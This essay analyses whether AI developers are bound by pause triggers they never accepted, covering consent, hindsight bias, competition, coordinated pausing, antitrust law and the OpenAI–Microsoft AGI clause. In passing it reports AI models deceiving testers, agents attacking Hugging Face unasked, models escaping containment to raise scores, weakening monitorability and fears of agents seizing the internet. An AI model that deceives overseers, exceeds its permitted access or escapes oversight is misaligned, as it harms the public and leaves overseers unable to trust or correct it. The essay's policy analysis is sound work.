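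A developer that rejects the 2020 list could resemble either the owner of the painting or the winning player. It may have learned something relevant since 2020, for example that models which sometimes deceive their testers can still be useful under close monitoring. It has also acquired revenue, investors and a position to defend. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the developer's reason for refusing would have persuaded it in 2020, before it had anything to lose. Evidence that deception is rare and easy to detect would pass this test, while the cost to a planned share sale would not. (Some developers could not have agreed to anything in 2020. Anthropic dates from 2021 and xAI from 2023.)

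Used in this way, the imagined agreement helps show whether a trigger is fair. It doesn't create an obligation that the company has failed to meet, and a critic who relies on it still has to defend the trigger on its merits.

### Being obliged by the danger

People also have duties they never agreed to. A driver must take care not to hit pedestrians, and a factory owner who poisons a river can't excuse himself by saying he has no contract with anyone downstream.

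T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a test for duties of this kind. On his account, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it, whether or not anyone has accepted those principles. To apply the test, one compares the objections of the people a principle would burden with the objections others would have to the alternatives. Dworkin's criticism doesn't defeat this test, because Scanlon uses agreement to weigh reasons and doesn't claim that anyone has made a promise.

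Developers and their customers could reasonably reject a principle that a developer must stop whenever its models meet a list some outsider wrote, since anyone could then halt any project and two critics could write conflicting lists. But people exposed to a serious risk of death could reject a principle that lets a developer impose that risk as long as it never promised not to, because they never agreed to bear it. An appeal to consent therefore weakens the developer's case, because if it matters that OpenAI didn't accept the critic's list, it must also matter that most people on earth haven't accepted the risks from OpenAI's models.

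A more moderate principle seems hard to reject. A developer with good reason to think that its model could cause a catastrophe must take precautions in proportion to the risk, and must stop if no lesser precaution is adequate. The developer can object that this costs money. Patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help find have a stronger objection, because they may die if it is delayed. These objections affect how probable the danger has to be and how long a pause should last, but they don't seem strong enough to justify rejecting the principle.

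This duty comes from the danger, which a trigger can only describe. Suppose that people living beside a chemical plant announce, without the operator's agreement, that it must shut down if the pressure in a tank passes 10 bar. If the tank is likely to burst at 11 bar, the operator must shut down at 10, and would have to even if the neighbours had said nothing. But the operator has no duty to shut down at 10 if the tank is safe up to 50 bar, unless it had promised the neighbours that it would.

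The same distinction applies to AI developers.

| Situation | Developer that accepted the trigger | Developer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| A model meets the trigger and is seriously dangerous | Must carry out the stated duty, and anything more that the danger requires | Must take the precautions that the danger requires, which may differ from the stated duty |
| A model meets the trigger but is not seriously dangerous | Must carry out the stated duty until it has properly changed the commitment or obtained a release from it | Has no duty to stop |
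| A model is seriously dangerous but does not meet the trigger | Must take the precautions that the danger requires | Must take the precautions that the danger requires |

The best reason for wanting developers to accept triggers in advance is that people often can't tell whether a model that meets a trigger is seriously dangerous. Once a developer has accepted a trigger, a critic only has to show that the model meets it. If the developer hasn't accepted it, the critic has to show that the danger is great enough to justify the measures it requires, and the developer can dispute every part of that case.

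A trigger that the developer never accepted can still serve as evidence in that dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that current methods of building AI will lead to catastrophe at 10 percent. If the methods are dangerous, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that models would be deceiving their testers by now, and if they are safe, a 30 percent chance. When she sees models deceive their testers, her estimate should rise to

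(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25 percent

That probability is above the 20 percent needed to justify a pause that does a fifth as much harm as the loss it would prevent, and her original 10 percent was not. But if she had thought deception 90 percent likely whether or not the danger was real, seeing it should leave her at 10 percent, however many people had called it a trigger. The behaviour is evidence of danger only to the extent that it would appear more often if the danger were real.

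*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case on the danger itself. It argues that opponents of restraint should face the possibility that AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless restraint gives alignment research more time. That reasoning does not depend on what anyone signed, or would have signed, in 2020. The retroactive argument would lose little if it relied on the danger instead of imaginary commitments, and companies could no longer object that they had never agreed.

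### If the developer once endorsed the trigger

If a developer has endorsed another party's trigger, how far the endorsement binds it depends on who spoke and how definite the words were. The International Law Commission's principles for states are a useful guide. Under them, a declaration binds a state only if someone with the authority to commit the state made it in clear and specific terms. If its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. By analogy, a chief executive's announcement that the company will stop at a stated test result could commit the company, but a researcher's remark to a friend could not. The researcher might still owe the friend an explanation if the company does something else.

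Under the principles, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. These factors are mixed for Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause. The policy allowed for revision, which favours Anthropic. Some people say they made career decisions because of the pledge, which counts against Anthropic to the extent that they are right. Anthropic also cited changed circumstances, mainly slow governments and the difficulty of securing models against state-backed thieves. This defence is weaker, because the Commission means a radical change and Anthropic could have foreseen both problems in 2023. On balance the withdrawal doesn't look arbitrary, but it would if the policy hadn't allowed for revision.

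A developer that may withdraw its endorsement can still owe something to those who relied on it. Scanlon argues that someone who has carelessly or deliberately led others to expect that he will act in a certain way must take reasonable steps to keep them from suffering serious losses if he does not. A timely warning may be enough, and he need not always do what they expected.

A general pledge gives a critic fewer grounds for complaint. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, and several never published any. A critic can fairly accuse those companies of breaking their word, but can't write a list of thresholds and claim that the companies agreed to it.

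An old endorsement is also useful evidence because it avoids the hindsight that weakens the retroactive list. If a developer's leaders said in 2022 that some behaviour would be alarming, and a model now shows it, they can't dismiss the concern as something critics invented afterwards. If they have since learned that the behaviour is harmless, they should be able to explain how they know.

### What a trigger can do without binding anyone

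A critic can put a prediction on record by publishing a dated list of behaviours before models have shown them. To be useful, each entry should describe a behaviour that observers can check for and the harm that the critic expects to follow. If the behaviour then appears and the harm does not, the critic has to lower their estimate of the danger. Sceptics find it easy to dismiss a list written after the event, partly because its author didn't take that risk.

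A published trigger can also be used to judge developers that never accepted it. The assessors who scored developers' safety frameworks in 2025 didn't need the companies' permission. Journalists and investors could use a critic's list in the same way, by asking each company which items it rejects and why. A company may have good objections to some items, and stating them publicly would at least let others examine them.

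Most such lists rest on the hope that pressure from employees, customers and governments will make them more binding. In international law, one state's assertion became a general rule within thirteen years. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American rights over the continental shelf off the US coast. Other states hadn't agreed to this, but as the International Law Commission recounts, they responded with comparable claims, and in 1958 the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf adopted the doctrine.

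AI developers have less reason to follow such an example. A coastal state that copied Truman gained a claim to its own continental shelf, whereas a developer that copies a trigger for pausing accepts a limit on its own work and may fall behind rivals that don't. Critics therefore have to rely more on persuasion, which is harder if they overstate what companies have agreed to, because a company accused of breaking a promise it never made can deny the promise without discussing the danger.

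Asking a question may work better. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests asking people who think the risk is far-fetched what would change their minds. Critics could similarly ask a developer that rejects their list which test result, if any, would make it stop. If the developer gives a specific answer in public and commits to acting on it, it has written its own trigger.

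## Reasons a developer may give for refusing a trigger

A developer that rejects a critic's list of triggers usually gives reasons beyond never having agreed to it. Without that agreement, the developer isn't bound by the list, but it still has a duty to guard against serious danger, so its objections to the triggers themselves need an answer. It may object that the wording is loose, that the tests measure the wrong thing, or that rivals will carry on regardless.

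### Vague wording

The third item in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* requires a pause once AI shows "some degree of agentic capabilities". A developer could fairly object that it cannot follow this requirement because the item comes with no test. On a generous reading, programs that learned to win video games had some degree of agency well before 2020. Companies want more detail even for triggers they intend to adopt. Chris Painter of METR recalls in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that developers often ask which tests can stand in for each dangerous capability and who could help run them.

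The critic can reply that a warning only has to show possible danger, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though burnt toast sets it off. But people tolerate its false alarms because checking the kitchen takes a minute. A loosely worded warning can justify an investigation much more easily than it can justify an industry-wide pause.

Developers' own thresholds require judgement too. Anthropic's use the word "significantly" and OpenAI's use "many", and OpenAI concedes in its November statement on shared standards that interpreting them will inevitably take "some degree of judgment". The problem isn't limited to companies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that contested judgement calls about blocking a model seem "intractable to avoid", given how little anyone knows about assessing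 the risks. A developer that accepts judgement in its own framework can't reject someone else's trigger merely because it requires judgement.

A developer can point out that its framework specifies who judges whether a trigger has been met, while the critic's list does not. The critic could fix that by naming someone. Lifland, for example, would give the government the power to block models. He sees many huge problems with this, but trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. He is more hopeful about limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without deciding how dangerous any model is.

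Vagueness matters only in borderline cases. "Tall" has no exact definition, but nobody doubts that a seven-foot man is tall. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked targets nobody had asked them to, which is hardly a borderline case of agency. A stronger objection to "some degree" is that it sets the bar so low that clearing it is little evidence of danger. That is a good reason not to stop at that level, but a developer that gives this reason should be willing to say what degree of agency would worry it.

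### Tests that may not show danger

A model may not be very dangerous even if tests clearly show that it has an ability. Painter reports that many companies ask whether the tests measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. A model that explains a step in making a pathogen adds little danger if people can find the same explanation through a web search.

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment also cautions that a model may pass a test because it memorised similar problems in training. It adds that the danger depends partly on conditions outside the model. For example, strict controls on DNA synthesis might stop an amateur from making a weapon even with expert advice. Amodei argues that the risk of misuse also depends on the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them, and that the right choices can make this risk very small.

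The developer's best objection is probably that its safeguards reduce the risk, because its duty to people who never agreed to that risk depends on how much danger they actually face. But the developer has to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI accepts this in principle and proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold.

A high success rate may not be enough. Imagine that a developer's safeguards block 98 percent of attempts to get forbidden help. A user who makes 50 independent attempts then has a

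1 − 0.98^50 = 64 percent

chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account after the third. To show that the model is safe, though, the developer would need to report how it fares against people who keep trying, as well as how often it blocks a single request.

Developers used to have an easier reason for refusing, which was that their models lacked the dangerous capability. Painter said in February 2025 that this was getting harder to argue. METR had spent months building AI research tasks that would take human experts eight hours, and models did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected developers to have to rely on internal controls and monitoring instead. By November 2026, however, OpenAI was reporting that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A developer that refuses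 a trigger because it monitors its models closely should explain how it has dealt with this difficulty.

A harmless incident may also reveal a flaw that will matter more in a stronger model. Amodei makes this argument about the Hugging Face attack in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

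If that reasoning is sound, a developer can't dismiss an escape just because the container was a toy, since what matters is why the model escaped. A model that escapes because a tester told it to try has shown an ability, but one that escapes unasked to improve its score has shown a tendency that a more capable successor may share. The developer can still refuse to pause if it has evidence that its safeguards contain the tendency, but it will need new evidence for each new model.

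### Lists written in hindsight

A developer might ask how many other triggers the critic could have chosen, since the critic picked these three after seeing what models could do. Suppose people might reasonably have written 20 triggers in 2020, and models had a 30 percent chance of meeting each one by now, whether or not the models were dangerous. Models would then have met about six of them. If the triggers are independent, the chance that models have met at least three is about 96 percent, so a critic looking for three would nearly always find them.

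An assumption more generous to the critic is that the chance of meeting each trigger is 30 percent if current AI methods are safe and 60 percent if they are dangerous. The table shows how much different reports should then change the odds of danger.

| What an observer learns | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | Effect on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models met all three triggers on a list fixed in advance | 21.6% | 2.7% | Multiplied by 8 |
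| Models met at least three of the 20 possible triggers | Almost 100% | 96.5% | Multiplied by 1.04 |
| Models met exactly 12 of the 20 | 18% | 0.4% | Multiplied by about 47 |
| Models met exactly 6 of the 20 | 0.5% | 19% | Divided by about 39 |

Three met triggers are therefore decent evidence if the critic committed to them beforehand, but almost no evidence if the critic picked them out of 20 afterwards. In the last row, where models have met six of the 20, a critic who mentions only three of those is drawing an alarming conclusion from a record that is reassuring on these assumptions.

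The same calculation shows that a critic could rescue a retrospective argument by counting how many of the 20 triggers had been met. That would be much better evidence than three chosen examples, and if 12 had been met, the developer would have a lot to explain. The real effects would be smaller than the table suggests, because the triggers aren't independent. One general improvement in models could meet several of them at once, so three met triggers may be little more evidence than one.

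A developer may also object that an old list is outdated, and Karnofsky's primer supports this objection. He warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards people were then focusing on might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A list from 2020 would be older still, and a developer can fairly prefer what researchers know now. But researchers now also know about the Hugging Face attack, which would be alarming even if nobody had ever written a list. The objection therefore defeats an argument that counts met triggers, but it doesn't justify ignoring the incidents themselves.

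### Pauses with no stated end

The critic's pause would last at least until AI safety researchers agree on what mitigations are warranted, but the post doesn't specify which researchers must agree, or how many. If all 100 members of a group had to agree, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the group would accept it only 37 percent of the time. Real researchers disagree far more than that. A company could reasonably refuse to start a pause that a single researcher could prolong indefinitely.

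When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that models offered plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that gave this reason in 2023 may have been right, but by Amodei's account it no longer applies.

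His old question also suggests how to decide when a pause should end. If the pause exists so that researchers can do particular work, such as finding a reliable way to detect deception, it can end when they finish that work.

A pause may also end too abruptly. Karnofsky warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that a pause might end because developers found methods the rules didn't cover or adopted attractive but inadequate safeguards, or because the public decided that the pause's supporters had "cried wolf". AI might then advance much faster than it would have without a pause, amid a fiercer international race.

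Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, thinks the opposite fear, that a stopped industry would stay stopped, is overblown (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its builders believe, people won't forget about it. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

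Her argument is persuasive about society as a whole but less reassuring for a single company, which could run out of money long before society changed its mind. It also doesn't cover Karnofsky's sudden restart.

Critics can fairly easily add the missing end condition, and others have already proposed pauses that include one. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers stop certain research each time a model fails a set of tests, notify one another, analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place before they resume. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. A third option is a six-month pause that expires unless an independent panel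 finds that the danger remains, so that a holdout could not prolong it simply by refusing to agree.

Developers don't always set a clear ending for their own pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from December, complains that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied enough to end its current pretraining delay. Anthropic accepts an open-ended pause that it controls, so its objection to the critic's version would have to be partly about who decides when the pause ends. A developer in that position should say so. If it rejects the critic's version for lacking a clear ending, it should propose a better pause rather than carry on as before.

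### Competition

A developer might accept that a trigger is clear, well founded and temporary, and still think it foolish to comply alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, and described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

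A simple game shows how this pressure works. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is A's dominant strategy because it is better for A in both cases. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

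The options could instead be to continue or to adopt a conditional pause, in which a developer pauses if and only if the other verifiably does.

| | B adopts the conditional pause | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the conditional pause** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A continues** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts the conditional pause, A gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 either way. The conditional pause is therefore never worse for A, and it is better when B adopts it too. Neither developer can end up with 0, because neither ever pauses alone. A developer that objects to a trigger only because of competition therefore has no reason to refuse a conditional version.

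This result depends on each developer seeing what the other is doing. Suppose B could fake a pause for a quarter of the period before A found out. A would get 0 for that quarter and 1 for the rest, an average of 0.75, compared with 1 if it openly continued. But A gains 2 if B is sincere and loses only 0.25 if B is not, so the conditional pause is still worthwhile if A thinks there is at least about an 11 percent chance that B is sincere. B wouldn't do better by cheating either, since it would average 1.75 instead of 3. It would gain only if it could hide the cheating for more than two thirds of the period.

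A conditional promise can also mean little if its condition is unlikely to be met. Tech Trenches, repeating a criticism it made in June, calls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only about one third. A more serious offer would depend only on the rivals close enough to overtake the developer.

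A developer could also dispute the payoffs. The payoff of 4 for continuing alone assumes that getting ahead is good for the developer that does it. If the danger of building alone cut that to 2, A would prefer to pause whenever B paused, and the two developers would only need to reassure each other that they would pause. If racing each other were also worse for A than being left behind, A should pause whatever B did.

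Zvi Mowshowitz takes something like this last view in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and should ideally tell others to stop too. He is replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports working towards a global pause but objects to a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). SURA's supporters hold that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects other developers to continue.

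According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on having companies that take alignment seriously, and calling on those same companies to stop would sacrifice that chance.

Alexander's argument could justify continuing if a developer is more careful than its rivals and its presence makes the race safer. But every developer can believe this about itself, and they can't all be right. A developer that relies on this argument should let outsiders compare its safeguards with those of its rivals. The game also includes payoffs only for the two developers, not for the people who might be harmed, so it can explain why a company would continue but can't show that the company is entitled to.

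Competition is a weaker excuse when the duty is small. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they suspect the true figure is a little higher. If that is roughly right, a company that takes such a precaution alone falls only slightly behind its competitors.

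Developers have accepted larger losses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still listed its shares in November. A company with no lead would find such a delay harder. Painter describes a more difficult case: some startups have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one might have to move its entire team off research to put strong security in place. That is a real hardship, but it doesn't justify going without the security, just as a restaurant that can't afford a fire exit isn't allowed to open without one. If a startup's next model would be dangerous to leave unprotected, the startup can build a less capable one.

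### Moving the line

Critics complain that a developer might reject one trigger as vague, a more precise one as a poor proxy, and a third because rivals are close behind. Each reason could be sound by itself, yet no trigger would ever take effect. A commenter on *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that looking back at earlier standards could counter the boiling frog problem, in which people accept a change in small steps that they would have refused all at once. If models became 10 percent more alarming every year and a developer compared each year's models only with the previous year's, it would never see an increase of more than 10 percent, even though its models would be about 2.6 times as alarming after ten years.

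The developer can answer that some thresholds were set in the wrong place, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy in 2026. This is sometimes true, and a rule that nobody could correct would be a bad one. But if developers were only learning from experience, some of what they learned should make them stricter.

Amodei says that two developments in 2026, AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack, convinced him that the industry must slow down. This counts against the suspicion that his earlier reasons for refusing were only a pretext. But he apparently hadn't said beforehand that either development would change his mind, so outsiders could not have held him to it. A developer that abandons a trigger can help most by replacing it with another, so that people still know when the developer would stop.

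A fair test of a developer's good faith is therefore whether it will name in advance a trigger it would honour. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, applied a similar test to opponents of SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. They wanted policy to be based on evidence, and models had not yet helped amateurs make biological weapons or carried out catastrophic cyberattacks. Transformer replied that people who wanted evidence first should say what evidence would be enough. It suspected that those who refused might really want to prevent any regulation.

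Several developers have passed this test on paper, since every safety framework METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. Statements from the two leading companies in November 2026 were less definite. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but it did not specify a limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

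OpenAI said that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor a model. It could turn that into a trigger by promising, for example, to stop a training run if its monitors missed more than a stated share of the sabotage attempts that outside testers planted.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely also lacks a test. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his legislative proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. He evidently accepts that a threshold could rightly stop a developer. He could strengthen his promise by publishing the threshold he would want such a law to contain and applying it to Anthropic's next model.

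A developer could also pass the test without committing to much, by promising to stop when a model seizes a national power grid. It should therefore say how likely its models are to meet the trigger in the next two years, and how much time would then remain to add safeguards before serious harm. A low probability doesn't prove bad faith, because a developer who thinks the danger is remote will naturally choose a trigger that is unlikely to be met. But a trigger that models would meet only after the harm had begun is useless, even if the developer chose it in good faith.

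Critics should also say whether strong evidence that a developer's safeguards worked would lead them to drop their demand for a pause. Critics who can describe such evidence give the developer something to aim for. Those who would want a pause anyway should say so and argue for it directly, because their conclusion doesn't depend on the list of triggers.

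## Agreements in which developers accept the same trigger

A developer that has named a trigger it would honour may still hesitate to act on it while its rivals keep developing. Several developers could deal with this by accepting the same trigger, each on condition that the others comply. Each would then have a claim on the others, which a critic's list of triggers can't create. No group of leading developers appears to have signed such an agreement with a duty to pause, though several have made offers that could lead to one.

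### What the parties have to settle

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that design their own successors, says that a credible pause would require the parties to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each party would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

Existing safety frameworks are a poor starting point for a trigger that has to be the same for everyone, because they can rate the same model differently. The parties would need to agree on a common test, fix its conditions in advance, and decide whether only the developer that fails it must stop or all of them must.

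The rule for lifting the pause affects how hard each party works to end it. If each developer may resume as soon as its own model is safe, it has a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to press the adjudicator for early approval. If nobody may resume until everyone is ready, the slowest developer can delay the rest, and a company that was already behind may be in no hurry.

An adjudicator decides whether a model has met the trigger and, later, whether work may resume. Developers decide this themselves under their own frameworks, but a rival that had stopped work would have little reason to trust their decisions.

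Anthropic expects compliance to be especially hard to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and because a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying that there is none, is much harder than for other technologies. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification can work, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

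How good the checks have to be depends on the penalty for cheating. Suppose a developer gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. Cheating is a bad bet when

q × L > (1 − q) × G, or q > G / (G + L)

If the lead gained by cheating is worth $20 billion and the penalty is $5 billion, inspectors have to catch more than 80 percent of violations to deter cheating. With a penalty of $60 billion, they have to catch more than 25 percent. A voluntary agreement has no penalty beyond lost trust, so it needs very good checks.

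### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* covers most of these points. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. Felstead studies antitrust law and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, and he summarises the scheme roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
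2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a notice and pause development of similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to mitigate it.
5. Work resumes once it meets defined safety thresholds.

If a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through most of a weapons project, an ordinary safety framework requires only that company to respond, and its rivals may never hear about the result. Careful testing then puts a company at a disadvantage, because the company that looks hardest for danger is the most likely to have to stop. Under coordinated pausing, a rival about to build a similar model also has to stop, so the company that reported the problem is less likely to fall behind.

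How well such an agreement works depends largely on which models count as similar. A narrow definition would let rivals continue with nearly the same model, while a broad one could stop work that posed no danger. Applying any definition also requires someone to see confidential details of several companies' models.

Linking developers in this way also multiplies false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each test four harmless models a year, and that the test wrongly fails a harmless model 5 percent of the time. A developer acting alone has about a 19 percent chance of at least one needless pause in a year. If any failure stops all five, the chance rises to

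1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

If the other developers paused only after a model failed a second, independent test, the chance that they would stop needlessly would fall to about 5 percent. But they would keep working in the meantime, and the second test might wrongly clear a dangerous model.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. Felstead compares three of them for the legal risk they create.

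| Version | What each developer accepts | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing in advance; each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because the developers have made no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one developer's failed test still holds back another's products |
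| Formal agreement | A commitment to the other developers to pause | Significantly higher; a court might condemn it without considering its purpose |

Voluntary pausing is the safest version legally, but it has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

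With a shared auditor, each developer makes its promise to the auditor, so a rival might have no claim of its own if the auditor overlooked a violation, unless the contracts gave the rival one. Developers in a formal agreement avoid this problem by making their promises directly to one another.

### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se and don't consider any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of their products are a standard example. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form, since the companies would be agreeing to stop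 developing and releasing what they sell.

The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to challenge in court. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't reach the same decision separately. Written commitments, duties to notify one another, inspections and penalties for defecting would help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A looser arrangement would leave less evidence, but each company would have less reason to believe that the others had stopped.

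This also makes a reciprocal trigger legally awkward. A company that decides alone to pause has made no agreement. But if it announces that it will pause when its rivals do, and the rivals publicly reply that they will join, a court could treat the exchange as an agreement even though nobody signed anything.

Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to let developers defend a pause by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where an association of engineers said its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results.

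The engineers' ban covered bidding on both simple and complicated projects, whereas a pause triggered by a failed test would apply only where someone had found a specific danger. Felstead also allows that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction.

Even if developers would probably win an antitrust lawsuit over a shared trigger, their lawyers may advise them not to agree to one. A lawsuit could take years, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could leave the developers owing $3 billion. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

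One remedy is clearer official guidance. When Felstead wrote in June, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. New guidelines could specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically. That would help, but it wouldn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

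Felstead's cleaner solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are plainly not conspiring with each other. He considers this the least likely remedy in the near term.

He doesn't want Congress to give AI companies a general exemption. The industry is already concentrated, and leading developers could use a pause to keep selling their existing models without paying to develop replacements. An exemption limited to pauses with a published trigger and an independent adjudicator would make this abuse harder.

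### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to the same capability trigger years before anyone proposed a joint pause. The trigger governed money and intellectual property rather than safety, but it shows what can go wrong when one party decides whether a trigger has been met.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of the technology it developed before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system that qualified as AGI.

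The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* criticises this definition as neither concrete nor easy to observe. The economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and it may be impossible to tell whether a system outperforms people at them until companies put it to work. Legal or ethical concerns could delay its use, so a system might have the ability for some time before anyone could show it.

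OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted a test based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they are a poor proxy for it, because a company might earn $100 billion from a product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn much less.

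OpenAI still had the sole right to decide. Fortune (2025) wrote that people saw this as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, however, would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than before.

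The agreement also contained a compute threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, limits on training compute would apply to Microsoft's models. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

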